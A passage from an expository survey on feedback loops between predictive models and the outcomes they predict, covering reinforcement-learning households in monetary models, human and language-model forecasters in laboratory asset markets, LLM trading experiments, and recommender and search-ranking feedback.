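Reinforcement learning appeared to produce very different results. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Monetary Model*, first circulated in 2021, Chen, Joseph and colleagues (2023) trained a single simulated household to choose its spending, bond holdings and working hours. The economy has two steady states: the central bank's target of 1% inflation a quarter, and a "liquidity trap" with inflation of 0.14%. They combined each with two tax policies, one that raises taxes enough to stabilise government debt and one that doesn't. They report that their household learned all four combinations, while adaptive learners can learn two of them.

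The difference is partly due to how the two learners make choices. An adaptive learner forecasts inflation and then follows decision rules that would be optimal if the forecast were right. The household in this study has no forecasting model or decision rules. It adjusts its choices towards whatever raises its long-run utility, and Chen and colleagues argue that its learning therefore doesn't depend on the local dynamics that determine E-stability.

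The program also has only one household, whose spending sets the price level, whereas households in a rational expectations equilibrium take prices as given. Because the learner moves prices while maximising reward, it searches for something closer to a performatively optimal plan than a performatively stable one.

The training procedure helped as well. The household tried random variations on its choices and learned from a memory of 25,000 past steps. It trained for 2.5 million steps, each representing a quarter, or 625,000 years in total. It also regularly restarted from a random point near the steady state under test, which an adaptive learner in a running economy cannot do because it has only one history.

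The limits that Chen and colleagues placed on the household's choices may matter most. Inflation in the program equals the household's chosen spending divided by output, so a limit on spending also limits inflation. The table shows the limits when output is at its normal level.

| Steady state under test | Inflation there | Inflation allowed | Middle of the allowed range | Inflation learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
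| Target | 1.00% | 0.5% to 1.5% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| Liquidity trap | 0.14% | 0% to 0.3% | 0.15% | 0.15% |

Neither range includes the other steady state, so the household never had to choose between them. Like the projection facility in adaptive learning, the limits gave the household a rough location for the answer. Each steady state also lies almost exactly in the middle of its range, so a household that just drifted to the middle would have scored nearly as well. The household's errors rose and then fell during training, which suggests that it was learning something. But Chen and colleagues warn that with a wider range the household may end up midway between the two steady states, and they found that results were often best when the range was centred on the right answer.

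The comparison with adaptive learning is also uncertain, because the study's version of the E-stability test requires one eigenvalue on each side of the limit, whereas the standard test requires all of them to be on the stable side. The experiment shows that a reinforcement learner can stay near a steady state that adaptive learners are thought to leave, if the designer confines the learner to that neighbourhood, but it is weak evidence that such a learner would find the steady state unaided.

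### Learners trapped by their own data

Kuriksha (2021), in *An Economy of Neural Networks*, objects that people don't have hundreds of thousands of years to learn, and gives each simulated household 100 years. Each household uses its own small neural network to decide how much to save as its income rises and falls. For the first 20 years, the household observes a parent who saves optimally. It then makes its own decisions and keeps adjusting the network's weights by reconsidering past choices. Wages and the interest rate are fixed, so b is zero for the economy as a whole. The only feedback is that each household's choices determine which situations it learns from.

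Many households learned to save sensibly, but others got stuck in one of two ways. For some, the network produced a negative savings level, which the rules forbid, so the program replaced it with zero. Small changes to the weights then made no difference to the outcome, and learning stopped. This is the failure in which the differential equation settles at a wrong forecast. Other households saved more and more, and once they were rich, they lost so little from each mistake that their weights barely changed.

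For simulated households with the less capable of two types of network, imperfect saving was as harmful as losing 12% of lifetime consumption. About 16% of these households had savings worth less than two months' pay, compared with 2.6% under rational expectations and 23% in a survey of US households. The traps are therefore one possible explanation for why so many people have almost no savings. The fit is imperfect, since 85% of the simulated households with savings this low still had them four years later, compared with 58% in the survey.

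Kuriksha found that learning often failed unless the networks also trained on situations from outside their own experience. Such situations made up half of the more capable networks' training examples, and their loss was only about 4% of consumption. These networks were also larger and updated more often, so the small loss can't be attributed to the outside examples alone. Outside examples serve a similar purpose to fresh human text in a generative model's training set, because the learner's own behaviour doesn't determine what they contain.

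Exploration is another way to get such data. Shi (2022), in *Can an AI agent hit a moving target?*, trained a reinforcement-learning household and then made the money supply grow faster. The household took many periods to adapt, and its old habits left it worse off in the meantime. Households that experimented more adapted sooner and made inflation less volatile. Households that had already lived through a structural change in the economy also adapted sooner.

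Some learners can escape a false belief without experimenting. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, considers a bank that uses a tiny network to predict its profit on each loan. Average profit is actually zero for every kind of borrower. The bank can lend to everyone, or pay extra to lend only to two kinds of applicant. If it believes that all other applicants would lose it money, it may restrict its lending indefinitely and never see evidence against that belief.

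The network can fit the bank's records in two ways. Either applicants' characteristics don't matter, which requires one weight to be zero, or they matter for everyone except the two kinds the bank serves, which requires two separate sums of weights to be zero. Many more combinations of weights come close to satisfying one condition than two. A learner who uses Bayes' rule to spread belief over all possible weights therefore comes to favour the first explanation. By Jin's formulas, the odds on the second shrink roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of loans. The bank eventually sees no reason to pay for restricted lending and stops it.

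Most companies train networks by gradient descent, which doesn't spread belief in this way. Since both explanations fit the records equally well, the average update is zero at either one, and a network that starts with the false explanation may keep it. Jin's theory doesn't guarantee that Bayesian learners settle on one action either. In some economies no action can persist, and the learner keeps switching even though its model includes the truth.

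### From simulated economies to deployed systems

Economists also use neural networks to compute equilibria, but success at that task provides little evidence about learning. In *Deep Learning in the Sequence Space*, Azinovic-Yang and Žemlička (2025) train networks to satisfy a model's equilibrium conditions directly, with an average error below 0.2%. The researcher has to supply those conditions, and a company retraining on recorded outcomes doesn't have them. *Equilibrium World Models* (2026) describes a method that converges to rational expectations as its training covers every state the economy can reach and its other errors vanish. A deployed model, however, gets data mostly from the states its own predictions lead to.

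A single simulation is enough to disprove a general claim, such as that a flexible network will always find an equilibrium it can represent. An operator can also use simulations to test a retraining schedule before release, by trying a range of values for the feedback parameter b and seeing which ones make the forecasts diverge. But measuring the actual feedback requires data on how people respond when the predictions change.

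The simulated learners also differ from commercial systems in ways that could make the commercial systems more or less stable. In Ashwin and colleagues' economies everyone uses the same network, so individual mistakes don't cancel out. This assumption is reasonable for users of a single navigation app, though strange for households. The networks also start with no knowledge of economics, unlike the language models that researchers have since asked to forecast prices. The modeller decides in advance how people respond to a forecast, whereas real users may change their response once they learn how the system works.

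## Laboratory markets with human and AI forecasters

In a learning-to-forecast experiment, researchers set how the market responds to forecasts, but real people make the forecasts, unlike in the simulations, where researchers also decided how the learners would forecast. Six participants at separate computers predict the price of a good in each of 50 rounds. They don't trade. A program averages their forecasts, puts the average into a price equation and shows everyone the resulting price. A perfect forecast earns 1,300 points, the points fall with the square of the error, and an error of 7 or more earns nothing. Participants see past prices and their own past forecasts but not anyone else's. The instructions describe the market only in general terms, so only the experimenters know the exact values of m and b.

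### Equal feedback with opposite signs

Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2009), in *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback*, compared self-defeating and self-reinforcing feedback of the same strength. They ran the experiment in Amsterdam in 2003 with 78 participants, mostly students. Six markets worked like a crop market:

price = 117.1 − (20/21) × average forecast + noise

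The other seven worked like a market for shares, where people buy more if they expect a higher price:

price = 2.9 + (20/21) × average forecast + noise

Both equations have their fixed point at 60, and the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.5. *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2004), an earlier account of the same experiment, explains why the symmetry mattered. In previous experiments, participants in share markets forecast two rounds ahead and those in crop markets only one, so the markets differed in forecasting horizon as well as in the sign of the feedback.

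Theory predicts that prices converge under both kinds of feedback, because b lies between −1 and 1. Prices swung widely for a few rounds under self-defeating feedback and then settled near 60, in most markets well before round ten. They drifted slowly above and below 60 under self-reinforcing feedback. Most of these swings seemed to be shrinking, but in two of the seven markets the price hovered above 60, and it was unclear whether it would ever reach 60.

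The forecasters agreed with each other sooner in the markets that took longer to converge. Most forecasts were within 5% of the price by round 4 under self-reinforcing feedback and by round 8 under self-defeating feedback. *Market Psychology, Animal Spirits and Reflexivity* (Hommes, 2013) describes a self-reinforcing market in which participants settled on a price of about 30, half the equilibrium, within two or three rounds. Muth had argued that differences between individual forecasts don't matter as long as their errors are not strongly correlated. In this experiment the errors were strongly correlated, and those shared by the whole group made up, on average, more than 60% of the total squared error under both kinds of feedback.

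The table shows why a group can agree on a wrong price in one market but not in the other. All its figures are calculated from the two price equations.

| | b = 20/21 | b = −20/21 |
|---|---|---|
| Price if all six forecast 30 | 31.4 | 88.6 |
| Each forecaster's pay, out of 1,300 | 1,246 | 0 |
| Distance from 60 at which a shared forecast earns nothing | 147 | 3.6 |
| Gap left after 50 rounds if everyone averages all past prices | about 83% | under 0.1% |
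| Gap left after 50 rounds if everyone repeats the last price | 9% | 9% |

With b = 20/21, the price is almost as far from equilibrium as the shared forecast, so the forecast error is only 1/21 of the forecast's distance from equilibrium. People who all forecast 30 earn 96% of the maximum and have little reason to change their forecasts. Similarly, if b is close to 1 for a deployed model, an operator who monitors only the forecast error could easily miss that the model is far from its fixed point.

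The fourth row uses the power law for equal weighting. The remaining gap is 50^(−1/21), or 83%, so learners who average all past prices would close only about 17% of the gap over the whole experiment. With b = −20/21, the same learners would have about 2% of the gap left after two updates. Averaging can therefore explain the fast convergence in the crop markets. In the share markets, averaging would raise a price starting at 30 to only about 35 by round 50, without the swings the experimenters saw.

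Repeating the last price as a forecast doesn't explain the results either. It would bring share prices steadily towards 60, again without swings, and make crop prices jump from one side of 60 to the other for all 50 rounds. Many participants in the crop markets did start this way, but most of them stopped after one bad miss.

### What trend-following adds

Many participants in the share markets expected the latest price change to continue. A simple version of this rule is

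forecast = last price + trend coefficient × last price change

The average coefficient in Heemeijer and colleagues' data was 0.67 under self-reinforcing feedback and zero under self-defeating feedback, according to del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*

Calculations from the linear equation again show that the effect on the market depends on the size of the coefficient. If all six forecasters use 0.67 and the price starts at 30, it gets within about 7 of the equilibrium of 60 in ten rounds and hardly overshoots, so moderate trend-following speeds up convergence. If they use 1, the price rises to about 81 and then swings around 60 with a period of about 29 rounds, and each turning point is about 70% as far from 60 as the last. Above 1.05, the swings grow. The slow swings in the experiment therefore probably came from participants who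 followed trends more strongly than average, or from disturbances. Occasional wild forecasts, which looked like mistakes, also moved the price much more in these markets than in the crop markets.

Under self-defeating feedback, the swings grow once the shared coefficient exceeds 0.025. Anyone who projects a rise in such a market usually sees the price fall, so using the rule soon loses money.

Under self-reinforcing feedback, by contrast, the data seem to support the forecasters' rule. If all forecasters follow trends with a coefficient of 0.67 and an analyst regresses the price on its last two values, the estimated trend coefficient is 0.64. The regression finds a real trend, but the forecasts created it by determining the price, so the estimates are the forecasters' own coefficients multiplied by 20/21. An operator who refitted such a model on only the newest batch would need about 14 rounds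 of retraining to halve the coefficient, while one who refitted it on the full archive would need about two million. If the feedback were negative, with b = −20/21, the first refit would reverse the coefficient's sign.

Hommes explains the two outcomes with a model in which people choose among four simple rules: adaptive expectations, which move the forecast part of the way to the latest price; weak trend-following; strong trend-following; and a more flexible trend rule that starts from a moving anchor. People switch to whichever rule has done best recently. Adaptive expectations come to dominate in the crop market and the two trend-following rules in the share market, and the simulated prices closely match the experimental ones. This match is weaker evidence for the model because the modellers chose rules similar to those they had already estimated from participants' forecasts. The model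 is still useful because the same four rules produce both outcomes when only the sign of b changes.

### Bubbles and forecasting horizons

Cars Hommes and three colleagues had found much larger deviations in an experiment published in 2008. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues describe the design and reanalyse the data in *Machine Spirits* (2026). Six participants predicted a share price for 50 rounds. The share paid an average dividend of 3 per round and the interest rate was 5%, so its fundamental price, the value of all future dividends, was 3/0.05 = 60. The price was the average forecast plus 3, divided by 1.05, so b is again 20/21.

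Five of the six markets nevertheless produced bubbles, which Saxena and colleagues define as a price above 300 for at least three rounds in a row. The peak price averaged about 790 across the six markets. The bubbles took about 16 rounds to build, and the price then fell to half its peak in about three.

Unlike in the later experiment, each price depended on forecasts for the following round, and forecasters knew prices only up to the previous round, so they had to look two rounds ahead. Someone who expects the latest change to repeat in full in both rounds adds it twice, which gives a trend coefficient of 2. Because this is well above the limit of 1.05, the distance from equilibrium would eventually grow by about 80% a round. In the one-round design, someone with the same belief adds the change once and stays just below the limit. This comparison is calculated from the price equations and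 is not a published explanation, but it shows how the same b can produce slow swings in one experiment and explosive growth in another.

The experimenters also rejected any forecast above 1,000, a limit participants discovered only when they tried to exceed it. This limit kept the price below 955. Once forecasts could no longer rise, the price could not rise either, which ended the trend that some participants had been following.

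*Are Long-Horizon Expectations (De-)Stabilizing?*, by Evans, Hommes and colleagues, found that markets were more stable when participants looked ten rounds ahead instead of one, even though looking two rounds ahead can be worse than looking one ahead. In the experiment, 240 people in groups of ten forecast the price of a chicken, which lays a fixed number of eggs each round and has a 5% chance of dying of bird flu. A program bought and sold chickens for them based on their forecasts. Some participants predicted the next price, and others predicted the average price over the next ten rounds. Prices were more stable with the ten-round forecasts because the market responded less to them. The table adds a calculated column showing how much of the gap equal weighting would close in 50 rounds.

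| Share of long-horizon forecasters | b | Gap closed by equal weighting | Markets that moved towards equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 18% | 7 of 18 |
| 30% | 0.86 | 42% | 11 of 18 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 51% | 10 of 13 |
| All | 0.75 | 63% | 13 of 14 |

The last column counts markets whose estimated final price was significantly closer to the equilibrium than their estimated starting price. Only 12 of the 63 markets, including 4 of the 14 with only long-horizon forecasters, met the stricter test of a final price statistically indistinguishable from the equilibrium.

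The lower b is only part of the explanation. Evans and colleagues couldn't reject pure trend-following for 56% of the short-horizon forecasters, while more than a third of the long-horizon forecasters fitted adaptive expectations. This difference also appeared in the mixed markets, where both types faced the same prices. Long-horizon forecasters also disagreed more with each other, which made it harder for the group to settle on a wrong price.

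Experience didn't prevent bubbles in the short-horizon groups. Most groups played several markets in a row, and bubbles sometimes appeared only in a later one. New markets also tended to start near the last market's final price, even though the experimenters had changed the dividend and therefore the equilibrium. Unlike in the 2008 experiment, nearly all the bubbles burst without reaching a limit on forecasts. Half of participants' expected pay depended on how many eggs they consumed, and some said they had tried to push the price down because the bubble was reducing how many eggs they could consume. People paid only for accuracy had no such reason to end a bubble.

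### Language models in the same markets

The instructions in these experiments are short texts and the answers are numbers, so a language model can take a participant's place. In spring 2024, Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes did this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models that are now long out of date. Six copies of a model forecast for 50 rounds in Heemeijer and colleagues' two markets. Each copy saw the full price history, and the researchers varied how many of its own earlier answers it saw.

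In the self-defeating market, people needed about 10 rounds to converge, GPT-4 needed 10 to 15, and GPT-3.5 needed about 25. In the self-reinforcing market, the price with GPT-3.5 swung widely, more slowly than with people, and did not converge. GPT-4 quickly settled at a price slightly above 60. Both models followed trends only in the self-reinforcing market, GPT-4 about as strongly as people and GPT-3.5 more strongly. Copies of the same model made more similar forecasts than different people did.

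GPT-4 converged in both markets when it could see its last three or five answers, but in neither when it could see only the latest one, even though it still had every past price. The researchers had told the models which kind of feedback they faced, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can work this out from prices.

The models' explanations did not reliably show what moved the market. In one GPT-3.5 bubble, the price stopped rising when one copy lowered its forecast by 2.5, even though the explanation in the same answer predicted a further rise. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute the lower number to randomness in how models choose words. Other copies then detected that the rise had stopped, and the price eventually began to fall.

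Saxena and colleagues tested 15 newer models in the 2008 market, giving them almost the same instructions as the human participants. Each market consisted of six copies of one model. The table gives results for people and for eight of the models. Peak prices are averages over all runs, including those without a bubble.

| Forecasters | Runs | Runs with a bubble | Average peak price | Rounds to peak | Rounds to fall by half |
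|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6 | 83% | 790 | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| OLMO-Think | 17 | 100% | 954 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 100% | 919 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| o3-mini | 6 | 100% | 913 | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| o3 | 6 | 100% | 810 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 40% | 428 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 6 | 0% | 95 | – | – |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6 | 0% | 61 | – | – |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 6 | 0% | 60 | – | – |

The first five models in the table formed bubbles. OLMO-Think's average peak is practically the highest price the rules allow, so the limit on forecasts probably ended its bubbles. Three models, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-3-Flash, stayed at or very near the fundamental price. The remaining seven, including GPT-4o Mini, neither formed bubbles nor stayed that close to the fundamental price. Their prices were fairly calm, but calm prices are not evidence of rational expectations, because at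 least 79% of each model's copies made systematically biased forecasts, compared with 69% of people.

Saxena and colleagues think that bubbles need moderately capable forecasters, because weak models don't extrapolate aggressively enough and the strongest ones calculate the fundamental price (3 / 0.05 = 60) and forecast that. An experiment with Qwen3-14B supports the claim about weak models. The model never formed bubbles with its step-by-step reasoning switched off and always did with it on. The claim about the strongest models rests on three models from two companies, but o3, a strong reasoning model for its time, formed a bubble in every run.

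### Markets with several kinds of model

Because a market in which everyone uses the same model is unusual, Saxena and colleagues also built one from six different models: two that had formed bubbles on their own (Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think), two that had been calm but biased (R1-Llama and Gemma), and two that had stayed near 60 (GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash). Bubbles formed in about half of the 50 runs, although only two of the six models had formed them on their own. In 12% of the runs, the first 25 rounds were fairly calm and the volatility came later, so someone who tested the market for only 25 rounds would have wrongly judged it safe.

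In some runs, the two models that had stayed near 60 must also have raised their forecasts. The price rose above about 655 in those runs, which would have been impossible if both had kept forecasting 60.

To see how they adapted, the researchers put each of them in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both started by forecasting the equilibrium price of 60, then began to follow the trend. This was a sensible response to the incentives, because one forecaster in six can't bring the market back alone. Changing its forecast by one unit moves the price by only 0.16. If the other five kept forecasting 600, the accurate forecast for the sixth would be about 569, and a forecast of 60 would earn nothing. A farmer who knows the equilibrium price faces the same problem when all the other farmers expect a different price.

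GPT-5 Mini adapted gradually, first forecasting the fundamental price, then blending it with extrapolation, and then extrapolating. Gemini-3-Flash adapted by predicting the other forecasters' forecasts and basing its own on them.

| Sixth forecaster | Its average pay per round | Rounds to peak | Rounds to fall by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 536 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Another Qwen3-14B | – | 6.6 | 8.6 |
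| GPT-5 Mini | 320 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

Gemini-3-Flash earned more and made the swings sharper, while GPT-5 Mini dampened them. The sharpening was mostly in the declines, since bubbles with Gemini-3-Flash built up only half a round faster than those with Qwen3-14B alone. Neither model earned close to the 1,300 points that a perfect forecaster would have.

Testing a model only against copies of itself can therefore mislead an operator about how it will behave among other models. Gemini-3-Flash was the steadiest of the 15 models tested this way, but it added to volatility when it had trend-followers to exploit. The half-and-half result comes from a single combination of models, however. Every market with five copies of Qwen3-14B formed a bubble, whichever model was the sixth, so mixed markets do not always have variable outcomes.

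### Models that trade

In another type of experiment, participants buy and sell shares themselves, and their earnings depend on their trading. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, used a market with 30 rounds in which each share paid a dividend averaging 0.7, cash earned 5% interest, and the experimenters bought back every share for 14 at the end. The fundamental price was therefore 14 throughout. They ran 19 markets with people and three with each of six models, with 20 copies of the model in each.

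The models kept prices much closer to 14 than human traders did. The root-mean-square deviation from 14 was 0.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.9 for GPT-4o, 1.8 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2.4 for Mistral Large, 4.2 for Grok-2 and 5.1 for GPT-3.5, compared with about 21 for the average human price. Henning and colleagues conclude that models behave more like textbook traders than people do and shouldn't stand in for people in such experiments.

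Some markets were still exceptions. Grok-2 and Mistral Large produced small bubbles and crashes, GPT-3.5's prices rose steadily without crashing, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell well below 14 before recovering. One of three markets that mixed all six models also formed a bubble.

The rules partly explain the contrast with Saxena and colleagues' bubbles. A trader who pays 40 for a share that the experimenters will buy back for 14 risks losing money, whereas a forecaster who correctly predicts 40 earns full pay. Paying only for accuracy removes the main reason to resist a bubble. Most retrained prediction systems are closer to the forecasters in this respect, because their training rewards accuracy and does not penalize them for the outcomes they help to cause.

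The choice of models matters too. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, put 14 newer models in a similar market, shortened to 20 rounds, and found bubbles. The models gave too much weight to recent returns when forecasting prices. They also acted on their forecasts more consistently than human investors, who often leave their portfolios alone when their expectations change. In a market where optimism raises prices, acting more fully on each forecast would tend to increase b.

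Ouyang and Sui made bubbles larger with prompts designed to strengthen particular biases and smaller with prompts designed to suppress them. They suggest that regulators could require such prompts as guardrails. But prompts may not work equally well on every bias. In *Extrapolation and Miscalibration in LLM Stock Return Forecasts*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) asked models to forecast the returns of real shares. Short-run returns on individual shares tend to reverse, but the models forecast that they would continue, and different prompts did little to correct this.

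Gusella and Vicario (2025), in *Generative Agents and Expectations*, had a model choose between following trends and relying on fundamentals, using data on the S&P 500 share index from 1990 to 2020. Its choices broadly matched earlier estimates of how real investors divide between the two strategies. The forecasts did not affect prices in either of these last two studies. The studies are therefore evidence that language models already tend to follow trends, but they did not test the feedback loop this tendency might create.

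### How far the results apply to retrained systems

Some of the models may have had prior knowledge of the experiment. Saxena and colleagues asked each one to identify it from the instructions alone. GPT-5 Mini, GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini-3-Flash could name the experiment and its main result, and Gemini-2.5-Flash could state the result. Gemini-3-Flash also sometimes cited the price equation, which wasn't in its instructions. No model could state how high the bubbles had risen in the human markets, and the smaller models couldn't identify the experiment or its result. The researchers conclude that prior knowledge doesn't drive their main findings.

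That is convincing for Qwen3-14B, which formed bubbles and showed no sign of having seen the study. It is less convincing for the three models that stayed near the fundamental price, because all of them showed some prior knowledge. They may have calculated 60 from the dividend and the interest rate, or recognised a textbook problem whose standard answer is 60. Either way, the result depends on an equilibrium that can be found with one division, whereas a platform's model cannot find m/(1 − b) for a video so easily. Heemeijer and colleagues deliberately withheld the supply and demand curves so that participants could not calculate the equilibrium, which makes their markets the better test of learning from prices alone.

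Developers have also released newer models than any in these studies. The improvements from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and from o3 to GPT-5 Mini suggest that newer models may keep prices at the fundamental value more reliably in single-model markets. Their behavior in mixed markets is harder to predict, because the model that reasoned most about its rivals also made price swings sharper. The samples are also small, with only six runs for each OpenAI and Gemini model in Saxena and colleagues' single-model markets.

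The main limitation of these experiments is that nobody retrained the models. Their parameters stayed fixed, and they adapted only to the prices and earlier answers in their prompts. Human participants similarly bring fixed habits to a two-hour session. The experiments therefore show how people or AI agents might respond to prices between retrainings, which helps determine b, but not what retraining would do. The linear calculation suggests that refitting a regression at b = 20/21 would gradually weaken a trend-following habit. A language model fine-tuned on records of its own successful trend-following might keep or even strengthen the habit, but none of these studies tested that.

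## Recommendation and search on deployed platforms

In the laboratory markets, participants saw a price in every round, however bad their forecasts had been. A video platform, by contrast, uses its predictions to choose which videos to show, and it records watch time only for those videos. Its predictions therefore affect which outcomes are recorded, as well as how large they are. They may also change what people like, and those changes can last after the model is replaced.

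### Exposure, placement and taste

Suppose 10% of the people who saw a new video would click on it. The platform shows it to 20 people and, by bad luck, nobody clicks, which happens 12% of the time. The next model predicts almost no clicks, so the platform stops showing the video and collects no more data on it. If the model keeps its old prediction when there are no new data, retraining leaves any prediction for this video unchanged, so m = 0 and b = 1, as for a generative model trained only on its own output. When a bad video has a lucky start, the platform keeps showing it and soon records how few people click, so the errors that last are mostly underestimates.

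Researchers call this kind of distortion exposure bias. Fybish and Susnjak (2025) point out in *When Predictions Shape Reality* that it also occurs in lending. If a bank uses a model to approve loans, its later data may cover only the applicants it approved.

Hardt proves that if every video gets some exposure and the model is flexible enough to fit each video separately, changing how often the platform shows each video doesn't change the best prediction of watch time per showing. Exposure then adds nothing to b. It does add to b if the model predicts total clicks, because more showings bring more clicks. With a less flexible model, exposure can lower b. For example, a high prediction may lead the platform to show a video to less interested people as well as its keenest fans, which lowers the average watch time.

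People click more on whatever is at the top of a list. In a single list, raising an item's prediction doesn't change its clicks until the item moves up a place, and then they jump. Averaged over many lists, placement's contribution to b is the chance that a one-unit rise in the prediction moves an item up a place, multiplied by the extra clicks from the higher place.

Changes in taste build up over time. Suppose each extra second of predicted watch time adds 0.05 seconds of interest by the next round, and 90% of any added interest carries over from one round to the next. A lasting one-second rise in the prediction then adds 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5 seconds in the long run. If placement contributes another 0.6, the total is 1.1 and retraining diverges. An experiment lasting only until the next round would find 0.65 and suggest that the loop was stable. (The contributions to b in this section are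 calculations from the linear equation, not published results.)

### Simulated recommenders

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users with fixed tastes, so any feedback had to come from exposure and placement. Each round had ten new items. Users chose based on both their own preferences and an item's place in the list, with second place counting 57% as much as first.

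In one version, the researchers trained each recommender once, after 50 rounds. In the other, they first trained it after ten rounds and retrained it on all past data in each of the remaining 90. They then measured how much the choices of similar users overlapped, compared with the overlap under ideal recommendations. After a single training, the overlap rose slightly and then returned to the ideal level. With repeated retraining, it kept growing for every recommender except one that recommended at random, and users did not benefit. The users who benefited least from the platform had generally become the most like their nearest neighbours. The comparison suggests that retraining itself makes people's choices more alike, although the retrained recommenders also began 40 rounds earlier.

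In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) simulated a user whose interests changed in response to recommendations. Their recommenders showed the user five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. Clicking an item changed the user's interest in it by a small fixed amount, and seeing it without clicking had an equal and opposite effect. For about half the items, a click raised interest, so interest tended to move further from neutral. For the rest, a click lowered interest, as if the user were getting bored, which pulled interest back towards neutral.

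Every recommender except the random one soon narrowed its selection to the five items that clicks reinforced most. Among the recommenders that chose items by the user's interests, the one that always knew the user's current interests exactly and showed the top five changed those interests fastest. Two standard learning algorithms that sometimes try uncertain items were slower, and random recommendations were slowest. Accuracy therefore doesn't protect against this kind of drift, and retraining couldn't correct the perfectly informed recommender because it made no errors.

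In a linear version of the model, a user's next interest in an item is (1 + k) × current interest plus a constant. When the recommender keeps showing the item, interest settles only if 1 + k is between −1 and 1, the same condition that applies to b in newest-batch retraining. Jiang and colleagues chose simulation rules that let interest drift without limit, so their results compare how fast recommenders cause drift but are not evidence that real tastes behave this way.

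In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) used real purchases on Amazon and listening records from the music site Last.fm to simulate two years of choices with eight recommenders, retraining each monthly. They varied the share of choices that users took from the recommender's list (the adoption rate) from 0 to 100%.

By the end, users who relied more on recommendations had usually spread their consumption more evenly across the items they chose, especially on Last.fm. On Amazon, total demand became more concentrated. For the recommender with the strongest effect, the Gini coefficient (0 if all items sell equally, close to 1 if a few take nearly all sales) was 0.71 with no adoption and 0.95 with full adoption. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) also reports broader individual purchases and more concentrated overall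 demand in online shopping.

Barlacchi and colleagues also found that individual diversity fell over time at every adoption rate, including zero, when nobody followed any recommendations. They conclude that the feedback loop gradually narrows what each person consumes, but the decline at zero adoption must come from the simulated users' own habits. When users chose for themselves, 80% of the items they considered were already popular or ones they had chosen before. The recommender's own effect is the difference from the zero-adoption case, which in most cases was an increase in individual diversity. The diversity measure is also odd, because it counts a listener who plays only two artists, equally often, as perfectly diverse.

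### Recommenders built on language models

Some newer recommenders generate a short code for each item they recommend, one symbol at a time, much as a language model generates text. Similar items share parts of their codes, so a click on one item can raise the predictions for a whole group. Yang, Sun and colleagues compared two such recommenders with two conventional ones in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026). They used language models to simulate 5,000 users shopping for office products and 20,000 shopping for toys over 15 rounds, and retrained the recommenders regularly.

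The generative recommenders generally showed each user a broader range of products, and different users' recommendations converged more slowly. But the codes the recommenders generated still became more concentrated. This effect was weaker in larger models, and stronger when the codes came from patterns in users' behaviour rather than product descriptions. The simulated users had to choose one item from every list, so they couldn't reject a bad list or leave the platform. Real users can do both, and a platform gets no further data from those who leave.

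In *EchoTrace*, Park, Lee and Lee (2026) studied recommenders that use language models to write user profiles, generate extra training data or rank items. By default, their simulation records every recommended item as consumed, which amounts to setting m = 0 and b = 1, so nothing can correct a bad recommendation. The simulation can also replace a share of these records with people's real choices, which lowers b by that share. The researchers report that language models can strengthen the bias towards popular items and add false information about users or items, and that recommendations gradually become polarised and self-reinforcing. The default setting shows the direction of a language model's biases, but not how large their effects would be if users could refuse recommendations.

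### An experiment on live search results

The simulations rely on assumptions about how strongly people respond to placement. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured this response in real searches to estimate performative power, the largest average change in people's behaviour that a platform could cause by choosing among a given set of actions. The background to the study was the European Commission's €2.42 billion fine against Google's parent company for favouring its own shopping service in search results.

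The researchers wrote a browser extension that rearranged search results before the user saw them. For each new search, it randomly chose an arrangement, such as one that swapped the first two results or hid the advertisements. Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 volunteers using the extension made about 57,000 clicks, nearly all on Google.

Google's top result got 43% of clicks, but only 24% when a browser extension moved it to second place. Moving it to third reduced its clicks by 63%. On Bing, moving the top result down one place reduced its clicks by 53%, though this estimate is much less certain because only about 1% of the clicks were on Bing. The largest reduction on Google was 66%, when a result moved down one place and also competed with advertisements and a shopping box.

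The drop from 43% to 24% puts second place at 56% of first, close to the 57% that Chaney and colleagues assumed. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because their simulation applied the discount to how much a user liked an item, not to the chance of a click.

To turn the 19-point difference into a value of b, we also need to know how often a higher prediction changes the order. Suppose a search engine ranks two results by predicted click rate, and one result's prediction varies evenly over a range of 40 percentage points from search to search. Raising the other result's prediction by one point then moves it into first place in 2.5% of searches. Each move adds 19 points, so placement contributes about 0.5 to b. If the range is only 20 points, the contribution is 0.95. Placement feedback is therefore strongest where the predictions are close together. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found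 larger effects for searches with more candidate results, which they suspect are closer in relevance, but they caution that the comparison is not causal.

Whichever result was in first place got the most clicks. A model that ranked by raw click counts would therefore have kept almost any order it started with, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe all the orders they tested as close to performatively stable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected there give no reason to change the model. Quality still affected clicks, since Google's original top result got more clicks in first place than the original second or third result did when the extension moved it there.

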